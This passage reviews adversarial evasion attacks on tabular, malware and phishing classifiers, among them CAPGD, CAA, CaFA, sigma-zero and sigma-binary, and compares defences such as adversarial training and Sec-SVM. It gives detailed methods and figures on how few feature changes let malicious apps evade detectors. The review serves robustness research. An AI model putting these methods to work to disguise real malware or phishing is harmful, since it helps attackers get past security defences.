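| One-way change | a number of connections that can't fall | masking in one direction |
| Valid category | exactly one column equal to 1 | projection |
| Relation between features | a hostname no longer than the whole web address | penalty or projection |
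| Feature computed from others | density, from nodes and edges | repair |

Masking sets the gradient to zero for any feature the attack is not allowed to change, or blocks changes in a forbidden direction. Projection replaces an invalid vector with a nearby valid one, for example by clipping values to their allowed range.

A penalty reduces the attack's objective by an amount that grows with the violation. For a hostname of length h in an address of length u, it could be max(0, h − u), which is 5 if the attack puts a 30-character hostname in a 25-character address. Penalties make invalid records less likely but don't rule them out. In the density example, the gap between 0.079 and 0.063 is only 0.016, and an increase in the loss might outweigh so small a penalty.

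Repair recalculates the dependent feature, here by setting the density to 38/600. This always restores the equation, but it changes a feature that the attack didn't select, so the classifier may output the correct label again.

In the six-feature example, if features can only be switched on, the minimum number of changes needed to evade the classifier rises from two to three, because evasion then requires switching on features 4, 5 and 6. If feature 4 were also fixed, no valid change would evade the classifier.

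A constraint can also affect which features an attack has to change without affecting how many. Suppose flips in both directions are allowed again, but feature 6 can be 1 only when feature 3 is 0. Removing feature 1 and adding feature 6 would now also require removing feature 3. Removing features 1 and 2 is still valid and brings the score to −1, so the minimum is still two changes.

Abusnaina, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *ML-based IoT Malware Detection Under Adversarial Settings*, constrained the Carlini-Wagner attack so that it could add nodes and edges to a program's graph but not delete them. They didn't have the programs' source code, so they could not turn the altered graphs into working programs. Satisfying the constraint is therefore not enough to make a record feasible.

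Studies enforce relations between features less often than any other type of constraint. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* found 28 studies that handle these relations, of which only 13 also handle fixed features and valid types and ranges.

### How CAPGD and CAA work

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, combine a penalty, projection and repair in CAPGD, a version of PGD for constrained data. It maximises the classifier's loss minus the sum of the penalties:

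L′(x) = L(x, y) − Σ penalty(x, ωᵢ)

where each ωᵢ is one constraint. The attack works as follows:

1. Start one run from the original record and another from a random point within the budget ε, which limits the ℓ2 distance.
2. Take a gradient step to increase L′, with an initial step size of 2ε, and project the result back within the budget.
3. Add momentum by combining 75% of this move with 25% of the previous one.
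4. Recalculate every feature that an equation defines in terms of the others.
5. Keep the vector with the highest L′ so far.
6. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased L′. Also halve it if the best L′ hasn't improved since then and the step size didn't change at that checkpoint.

With the default of ten iterations, the checkpoints come after iterations 3, 5 and 6, and after every iteration from then on. The attack explores the space with long early steps, then refines the result with shorter ones.

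An earlier attack, CPGD, uses the same penalties but starts only from the original record and shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule. With ten iterations, the published formula gives a first step of 0.1ε and makes each later step a tenth as long as the one before. If the steps follow this formula, all ten together cover only about 11% of the budget, which could explain much of CPGD's poor performance below.

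CAA, the combined attack, first runs CAPGD on every record, then runs a slower search, MOEVA, on the records where CAPGD failed. MOEVA is a genetic algorithm and needs no gradient. It repeatedly combines and alters candidate records and keeps those that do best at lowering the classifier's confidence in the right answer, staying close to the original and violating few constraints. It is set to produce 100 new candidates in each of 100 generations, which takes about 10,000 runs of the classifier per record.

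CAA counts a result as a success only if the record satisfies every constraint, receives the wrong label and stays within the budget.

### Success and running time

Simonetto and colleagues tested five types of neural network on four datasets: phishing addresses, credit applications, botnet traffic and survival in intensive care. They attacked one critical class in each dataset, such as phishing addresses, and measured robust accuracy, the share of those inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the attack, so lower values mean a more successful attack. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for six of the 20 combinations of network and dataset, with running times in seconds in brackets.

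| Data and network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 (1) | 18.2 (75) | 8.9 (17) |
| Credit, RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 (1) | 0.8 (50) | 0.0 (10) |
| Credit, STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 (3) | 55.4 (60) | 53.6 (57) |
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 (4) | 40.8 (107) | 40.8 (116) |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 (7) | 0.0 (157) | 0.0 (182) |
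| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 (5) | 13.9 (77) | 5.3 (25) |

CAPGD succeeded on 6,597 records where neither CPGD nor LowProFool, another gradient attack for tables, did. CAA left models with the lowest robust accuracy, or tied for it, in 19 of the 20 combinations. For STG on the credit data, a search attack called BF* did better and lowered it to 53.0%, but BF* took up to 418 times as long as CAA.

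Removing the repair at each step weakened CAPGD only on the credit data, which have nonlinear relations between features. TabNet's robust accuracy on those data rose from 6.3% to 30.4%. Removing the adaptive steps weakened CAPGD on all the datasets where it had worked.

All the gradient attacks failed on the botnet data, which have 756 features and 360 constraints, but MOEVA found valid adversarial examples for some networks. MOEVA's own failures were partly due to its settings. RLN still classified 94.0% of the attacked records correctly after 100 generations of search, but none correctly after 1,000. TabTransformer and STG withstood even the longer search.

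Allowing larger changes to features didn't always help the attack either. On the credit data, TabTransformer's robust accuracy under CAA rose from 2.2% to 7.1% when ε increased from 1 to 5, so the attack must have missed some changes that would have worked, as BIM did in TabAttackBench.

These results don't show how few features an attacker would have to change, because CAPGD and MOEVA limit the ℓ2 distance. The standard budget of 0.5 is also too small to flip any yes/no feature that runs from 0 to 1.

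Djilani and colleagues later used CAA to test TabPFN and other tabular foundation models. Another follow-up, *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), compared a new method with PGD, CPGD and CAPGD on the credit data. The new method fooled the network about as often and came much closer to satisfying the relations between features, though even a small violation can make a record impossible.

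### Learning the constraints from data

CAPGD needs a list of constraints, which someone usually has to write by hand. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts constraints from the training data instead, by finding combinations of values that almost never occur together. In a bank's marketing data, for example, clients with no earlier contacts always have "unknown" as the outcome of the previous campaign.

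CaFA then runs TabPGD, which scales its steps to each feature's range, rounds integer features to whole numbers and changes each categorical feature as a unit. An optional extension, adapted from Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack, freezes the least useful features one at a time. Finally, a constraint solver, which searches for values that meet a set of logical conditions, adjusts as few features as possible to satisfy the mined relations.

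Successful valid attacks changed 15–30% of the features on average, or about two to four of the 10–13 in each dataset. The extension cut the number of changed features by up to half. It also helped keep records valid, probably because changing fewer features disturbs fewer relations between them.

On phishing data with constraints mined by an older method, 87.6% of CaFA's records evaded the classifier and satisfied every constraint, compared with 67.1% for a tuned version of PGD. Before the solver corrected the records, the rates were 77.7% and 3.3%, so most of CaFA's advantage came from how it perturbed them.

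Mined constraints are approximate. On the bank data, 11.7% of genuine test records violated at least one constraint, and about a quarter of the records that Ben-Tov and colleagues deliberately made invalid satisfied them all. They also tried to reproduce altered vectors as actual phishing pages. This succeeded for at most about 55% of 11 pages, and using the mined constraints worked no better than simply changing few features. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses CaFA to test a different family of classifiers.

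### What TabularBench found about defences

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to test more than 200 models. It added a fifth dataset, on Windows malware, and compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the model also learns from altered records. The table shows percentage accuracy on the critical class.

| Data and network | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, CAA | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, CAA |
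|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| Credit, VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| Credit, TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Phishing, RLN | 94.4 | 10.8 | 95.2 | 56.2 |
| Phishing, TabNet | 93.4 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 91.8 |

Adversarial training helped most networks, but by very different amounts. Accuracy on one class isn't enough to judge a defence, because a network that labelled every address as phishing would score 100% with or without an attack. TabNet's jump to 91.8% could therefore partly reflect more false alarms. On the credit data, TabNet had the opposite problem and no longer recognised any of the critical class.

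Simonetto and colleagues also added artificial records to the training data, using five generative models and Cutmix, which mixes half the features of one record with half of another from the same class. No method was consistently best, but Cutmix, the simplest, came first in 7 of 20 cases. For TabNet on the phishing data, adding artificial records to adversarial training raised robust accuracy at ε = 5 from 0% to above 40%.

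The malware models lost at most two percentage points under attack, even without a defence. Simonetto and colleagues describe them as completely robust. However, many of the 24,222 features record whether a program imports a particular function or library, and the budget of ε = 0.5 may again have been too small to flip them.

### Combining whole program graphs

In the 2019 study, Abusnaina and colleagues also ran a test that kept the graph features consistent. They combined whole program graphs and recalculated the counts, density and other statistics from the combined graph. They report that the resulting programs still worked as intended.

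| Direction | Nodes in added graph | Misclassification rate | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware to benign | 2 | 7.67% | 34 |
| Malware to benign | 24 | 95.48% | 38 |
| Malware to benign | 455 | 100% | 1,123 |
| Benign to malware | 1 | 30.65% | 41 |
| Benign to malware | 64 | 57.60% | 69 |
| Benign to malware | 367 | 88.04% | 474 |

Abusnaina and colleagues conclude that larger added graphs cause more errors, but their other results make size look less important. In the malware-to-benign direction, three 63-node graphs gave error rates of only 8–23%, compared with 95.48% for the 24-node graph. The number of edges had no clear effect either. Abusnaina and colleagues suggest that the result depends heavily on how confidently the classifier labels the added program.

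JSMA had a similar success rate to adding the largest graph and took 0.78 ms, about 1/1,400 of the time. But JSMA only had to produce a vector, whereas adding a graph had to produce a program. The study doesn't report how many features changed for the combined graphs, so it doesn't show whether a consistent change to about four features would have been enough.

### Are unconstrained tests useful?

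One argument for unconstrained tests is that feasible records are a subset of all possible vectors, so a model that withstands every change within a budget also withstands every feasible change within that budget. Unconstrained tests are also fast, and they don't depend on a list of constraints that may be incomplete.

The opposing view is that these tests overstate the real risk, because an attacker can't use an impossible record. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier made of decision trees on 1,000 network records. They used HopSkipJumpAttack, which needs only the classifier's answers. Without constraints, the attack changed 81.8% of the predictions, but it put values as high as 247,739 in columns that should contain only 0 or 1. When restricted to whole numbers and valid categories, it changed 42.9%.

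An unconstrained test can also make a model look too safe, depending on how researchers score it. Silva and colleagues give less weight to distant and invalid records, which reduced the 81.8% to 0.12%. Their robustness score, averaged over several attacks, was 83 out of 100 for the unconstrained versions and 65 for the constrained ones. They warn that the unconstrained versions could lead someone to wrongly conclude that the model is robust.

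The best attack in their comparison was A2PM, which respected the constraints and changed 89.2% of the predictions. The unconstrained attack was therefore not a worst case, because the subset argument applies to the most harmful change that exists, which an attack may not find. TabularBench points to the same problem for comparisons between models, since with ordinary training, robustness to unconstrained attacks did not predict robustness to constrained ones.

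By the same subset argument, constraints can raise the minimum number of features an attack must change but never lower it. The unconstrained minimum is at most JSMA's count of four and may be smaller, so the minimum under constraints could be lower or higher than four.

Unconstrained examples can still be useful for training. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, trained botnet detectors on PGD examples, none of which satisfied the constraints. They tested the detectors with FENCE, an attack that keeps traffic features consistent. On one dataset, this training raised accuracy under FENCE from 0% to 100%, as did training on FENCE examples. PGD took about an eighth as long per example as FENCE.

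The same approach failed for Windows malware. The detector recognised 76.25% of files altered by AIMED, an attack that works on actual programs, and training on PGD examples raised this only to 76.83%. Training on AIMED's own examples raised it to 95.24%. Training on examples from a version of MOEVA left the rate at 75.75% even though they satisfied every listed constraint, so satisfying those constraints wasn't enough to improve detection.

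Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of the changes. In the botnet data, PGD and FENCE moved records in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88–0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For malware, the similarity between PGD and AIMED was 0.39, and AIMED moved records much further. The malware detector was a random forest, so PGD's examples had to come from a separate neural network, which also made the test harder for PGD. Using four times as many PGD examples made no difference.

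## How few changes are enough to evade a classifier

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the minimum number of changes needed to evade the classifier on that input. If an attack succeeds by changing four features, three might also have been enough.

In the 2019 malware comparison, PGD changed an average of 22.56 of the 23 features and JSMA changed an average of 4.00 against the same network. Both figures are upper bounds on the number of changes needed to evade it, and JSMA's is much tighter.

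The number of features changed in a failed attack is not a lower bound on the number needed for evasion unless the attack has ruled out every smaller set of changes. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, Podschwadt and Takabi tested an Android malware detector with 500 yes/no features. MalGAN, an attack that trains a neural network to produce altered vectors, changed 227 features on average, and the detector still caught every malicious app. JSMA got a third of the apps past the same detector and changed about two features on average.

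### The exact minimum for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with yes/no features, a short calculation gives the true minimum. Suppose the classifier flags x when its score s(x) is above 0. Flipping feature i lowers the score by

gᵢ = wᵢ if xᵢ = 1, and gᵢ = −wᵢ if xᵢ = 0

This gain is the same whichever other features flip, so the total drop from several flips is the sum of their gains. Sort the permitted flips from the largest gain to the smallest. The minimum is then the smallest k for which

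g₍₁₎ + g₍₂₎ + … + g₍ₖ₎ ≥ s(x)

The k flips with the largest gains lower the score at least as much as any other k flips, so if they don't evade the classifier, no set of k flips will.

In the six-feature example, the score is 4 and the sorted gains are 3, 2.5, 2, 1.4, 1 and 0.5. The largest gain is less than the score, but the first two add up to 5.5, so the minimum is two flips, as found earlier.

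The same method works for categorical features, where the gain is the weight of the current category minus the lowest weight of any other category. If features depend on one another, the calculation still gives a lower bound on the number of changes, because such constraints can only raise the minimum.

The method fails for neural networks because the gain from one flip can depend on other flips, as in the earlier classifier with an interacting pair. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) note in *σ-zero* that finding the smallest number of changes is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

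### Exact search in tree ensembles

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a feature is below 2, and ends at a leaf that holds a number. A tree ensemble adds the numbers from many trees, and the sign of the sum determines the label. Tree ensembles have no useful gradient, but they contain a finite number of tests, so a solver can search the possible combinations of test results.

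Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, express this search as a mixed integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers:

1. A 0/1 variable records the answer to each question.
2. Constraints keep the answers consistent. For example, a value below 1 must also be below 2.
3. Each tree has exactly one active leaf, and it must match the answers.
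4. The active leaves must add up to a score with the opposite label.
5. The solver minimises the number of features that differ from the original.

In one small example, a single tree returns −2 if the first feature is below 1, and 1 if it is at least 1 but below 2. Raising that feature from 0 to 1 changes the label, so the minimum number of features changed is one.

The solver repeatedly splits the problem into smaller cases and discards those that can't improve on its best solution so far. Its best solution when it finishes is the true minimum. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that if the solver proves the constraints have no solution, no adversarial example exists. The solver can also weight each feature differently, which is useful when some changes are harder to make than others.

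The search can take a long time. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even finding any input with a given label is NP-complete for tree ensembles, by translating a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, into trees. Each tree represents one clause and returns 1 if the clause is true, or a large negative number if it is false. The total is positive only if every clause is true, so finding an input with a positive total solves the logic problem.

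Attacking ordinary tree ensembles was practical in experiments by Kantchelian and colleagues. They trained seven types of model to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, then attacked 100 images that all seven classified correctly. The two tree ensembles were the easiest to evade by every distance measure tested, including the number of pixels changed. Evading them took smaller changes than evading two linear classifiers, although the ensembles were more accurate, with error rates of 0.20% and 0.25% compared with 1.5% for the linear classifiers.

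Those comparisons use exact minimums. For the neural network and a nonlinear support vector machine, Kantchelian and colleagues had to use approximate attacks, which give only upper bounds on the minimum. The support vector machine looked hardest to evade, but this could be partly because the attack on it was worse at finding the minimum.

### Early counts for Android malware

In 2016, Grosse and colleagues adapted JSMA to DREBIN's yes/no features. Their version only adds features, one at a time. They allowed at most 20 additions, all to the app's manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions.

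Across 35 combinations of network architecture and share of malware in the training data, the attack succeeded on 35–84% of the malicious apps that the networks had detected, with an average of 10.5–17.8 added features. The highest average is close to the limit of 20 and came from the network that was hardest to evade, so the averages may include failed attempts. If they do, and every failure used all 20 additions, the successful attacks on that network added about 13.7 features on average.

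Podschwadt and Takabi ran the same attack in 2019 with a limit of 25 additions. They used DREBIN, reduced to 500 selected features, and APDS, a smaller dataset of 398 apps with 330 permission features.

| Dataset | Malware missed before the attack | Malware missed after the attack | Average features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, 500 features | 5.6% | 33% | 1.89 |
| APDS | 11.7% | 100% | 13.57 |

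These figures don't show that the DREBIN detector is easier to evade with few changes. If the failed attempts had each used 25 additions, they alone would have raised the average above 16. The average of 1.89 must therefore either exclude the failures or include many that stopped early because no addition looked helpful. The attack always succeeded on APDS, so the APDS average includes the difficult apps as well as the easy ones.

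The APDS result also comes from few apps, since the published percentages fit a test set of 51 malicious ones. Podschwadt and Takabi report that an attack that only removes features was equally successful on APDS and needed fewer changes, so 13.57 is not the minimum if an attack may also remove features.

At least one of the paper's other counts can't be right as reported. An attack that alternately removed and added features raised the share of missed DREBIN malware from 5.6% to 27.0% with an average of 0.08 changes. If each newly missed app needed only one change, the average over all malicious apps would still be at least 0.21. The paper may have reported a net count, in which an addition and a removal cancel out. This wouldn't affect the JSMA figures, because JSMA only added features.

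### σ-zero: a smooth substitute for counting

Because the number of changed features has no useful gradient, σ-zero, the attack by Cinà and colleagues, replaces it with a smooth function. With δ for the change x′ − x and d for the number of features, it minimises

loss(x′) + (1/d) · Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

The loss is positive while the classifier is right and zero once it is wrong. With the default σ of 0.001, a feature that changes by 1 adds 0.999 to the sum, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91, and a change of 0.01 adds 0.09. The sum is therefore close to the number of changed features, except that very small changes count for less.

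Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and scale it so that its largest entry has size 1.
2. Move against the gradient and clip the features to their range. The step size starts at 1 and gradually shrinks.
3. Restore the original value of every feature that has moved by less than a threshold, initially 0.3.
4. Raise the threshold slightly if the vector evades the classifier, and lower it if not.
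5. Keep the successful vector with the fewest changed features so far.

With these settings, the first six steps on the six-feature example are:

| Step | Features changed | Score | Evades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −3.40 | yes |
| 2 | 3 | −1.89 | yes |
| 3 | 2 | 0.60 | no |
| 4 | 5 | −3.82 | yes |
| 5 | 3 | −2.37 | yes |
| 6 | 2 | −0.31 | yes |

While the vector evades the classifier, the loss is zero and only the smooth count has a gradient. This gradient is largest for the changed features that have moved least, so they return to their original values first. At step 3, the remaining changes are too small, the classifier flags the vector again, and the loss pushes all six features back towards evasion. At step 6, only features 1 and 6 differ from the original, by about 0.78 each. Rounding flips both features, and two flips are the minimum needed to evade the classifier.

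The restoring step is essential. Cinà and colleagues tested the parts of the attack separately and found that using the smooth count without this step changed every feature slightly.

σ-zero can evade image classifiers with far fewer changes than earlier attacks made. The table gives the median number of input values changed by elastic net, σ-zero and FMN on four networks. FMN is a fast attack newer than elastic net.

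| Images and network | Elastic net | FMN | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, M2 | 48 | 24 | 9 |
| Small photos, C1 | 90 | 26 | 11 |
| Small photos, C3 | 800 | 52 | 32 |
| Large photos, I4 | 572 | 58 | 23 |

σ-zero's results are still upper bounds. On another network for small photos, a competing attack, Sparse-PGD, fooled the classifier on 84.64% of images with at most 50 changed values, compared with 82.72% for σ-zero. On about 2% of the images or more, σ-zero therefore missed a change that was small enough.

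### σ-binary: counting flips in Android apps

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi adapted this method to yes/no features. Their attack, σ-binary, uses the same smooth count but applies priority rounding after every step and keeps the rounded vector that evades the detector with the fewest flips. Once the search converges, σ-binary also varies how far past the boundary the fractional vector must go, because a slightly different fractional vector may round to fewer flips.

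The tests covered eight Android malware detectors, each with 10,000 features. Four of them (KDE, DLA, DNN+ and ICNN) combine an ordinary network with a second detector that looks for adversarial examples. Three others use adversarial training. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded within each limit, the median number of features flipped in successful attacks, and the share of harmless apps that each detector flags.

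| Detector | At most 10 flips | At most 50 flips | No limit | Median flips | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 4 | 3.13% |
| Four with a second detector | 91.20–97.45% | 100% | 100% | 4 | 4.28–10.63% |
| AT-rFGSM | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 10 | 6.45% |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 30 | 9.61% |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 13 | 10.43% |

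Success rates at several limits on the number of flips are more informative than a single average. For example, AT-MaxMA is the hardest detector to evade with up to 50 flips, but PAD-SMA is slightly harder when there is no limit.

PAD-SMA had looked much stronger in an earlier evaluation, where 15 gradient attacks with no limit on the number of changes each succeeded less than 16.55% of the time. The new attack explains only part of the difference, because an ℓ2 version of PGD succeeded 79.90% of the time against PAD-SMA in Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's tests. They ran each attack for up to 10,000 steps, tuned its settings to each detector and used priority rounding, so much of PAD-SMA's apparent strength probably came from the earlier evaluation's weaker tests.

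The results for PAD-SMA also depend heavily on whether the attack accounts for PAD-SMA's second detector. When σ-binary ignored that detector, it succeeded on only 3.32% of apps, with a median of two flips. That median is lower than the 13 in the table because it covers only the few apps on which the attack worked.

σ-binary's failures don't prove that any app is impossible to disguise. If an attack can flip every feature, it can always turn the vector into that of a harmless app that the detector accepts. In that case, the 3–5% of attacks that failed against AT-MaxMA and PAD-SMA without a limit would be failures of the search.

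### Spreading the weights evenly

Spreading a linear classifier's weight more evenly across features can make evasion require more changes. No flip can lower the score by more than the largest absolute weight, so evasion takes at least as many flips as the score divided by that weight. If the example's total absolute weight of 10.4 were split equally among its six features, about 1.73 each, and the score were still 4, evasion would take three flips instead of two.

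In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on a linear Android malware detector. They trained their version, Sec-SVM, in the usual way but limited the size of each weight. This lowered the largest absolute weight from about 2.5 to 0.5.

Both detectors were set to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless apps, and the attack flipped the features with the largest weights first. The ordinary detector's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while Sec-SVM's fell that far only after 15. These results are exact because the classifier is linear and the attack treats its features as independent, so no attack restricted to the same flips could have got more apps past either detector.

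Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware when it was not under attack. It also needs many more features, because a model that relies on only a few has to give them large weights. Demontis and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between security and sparsity. Kantchelian and colleagues found the same pattern on digits, where a linear classifier trained to use few pixels was much easier to evade than one with more evenly spread weights.

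### Training on adversarial examples

In the σ-binary results, evading the detectors with adversarial training took a median of 10–30 flips, compared with 4 for the others. These counts are upper bounds on the minimum number of flips needed, so some of the increase may be due to a harder search rather than a larger minimum.

These detectors also raise more false alarms, and a detector that flags more apps can be harder to evade for that reason alone. In the six-feature example, changing the constant from −2 to 0 raises the score from 4 to 6 and the minimum number of flips from two to three, without changing the weights. This can't be the whole explanation, because ICNN flags 10.63% of harmless apps, slightly more than PAD-SMA, and its median is still four flips. Testing all the detectors at the same false alarm rate, as Demontis and colleagues did, would show how much of their resistance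 to evasion comes from flagging more apps.

Adversarial training may protect only against changes similar to those in the training examples. Podschwadt and Takabi trained a detector for the APDS data on examples from dFGSM, which adds features. JSMA's success rate fell from 100% to 27.5%, but attacks that only removed features still succeeded every time. The attack that alternated between removing and adding features succeeded 25.5% of the time.

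The amount of adversarial training also affects how often an attack succeeds. When Grosse and colleagues added 100 adversarial examples to the training of one network, their attack's success rate fell from 73% to 67%, but with 250 examples it rose to as much as 79%.

Kantchelian and colleagues trained a tree ensemble on more than 11 million altered images, each with at most 28 of its 784 pixels changed. Evading the new ensemble required changing more pixels than evading any other model they tested, but smaller changes under the other three distances. With only yes/no features, this trade-off can't occur under ℓ1 or ℓ2, because both then depend only on the number of features flipped.

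The solver hadn't finished its search on this ensemble after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues report the best solutions it found within an hour. This ensemble's high pixel counts are therefore upper bounds, while the original ensemble's are exact.

### Does using fewer features help?

Grosse and colleagues generally found that reducing the number of features made networks easier to evade, even though it gives an attack fewer options. Their attack succeeded about 62% of the time against networks trained on all the features, and up to 99% of the time against networks trained only on manifest features. That comparison favours the attack, because the attack could add only manifest features.

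Grosse and colleagues' other test is less affected by this problem. They kept only the features most informative about whether an app was malicious. With up to about 1,600 of these, the attack succeeded at least 70% of the time and added about 12.5 features on average, compared with about 15 for the original network. They explain that each remaining feature has a larger effect on the result, which fits the linear calculation.

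Podschwadt and Takabi suggest that selecting features may have made their DREBIN detector harder to evade, since JSMA succeeded on only a third of the apps. They didn't compare the detector with the same network trained on all the features, so this is weaker evidence than Grosse and colleagues' comparison.

The length of the feature vector is a poor predictor of how few changes are enough. JSMA changed an average of four features in the 2019 study, or 17% of the vector, while σ-binary changed a median of four against the plain Android network, or 0.04% of the vector.
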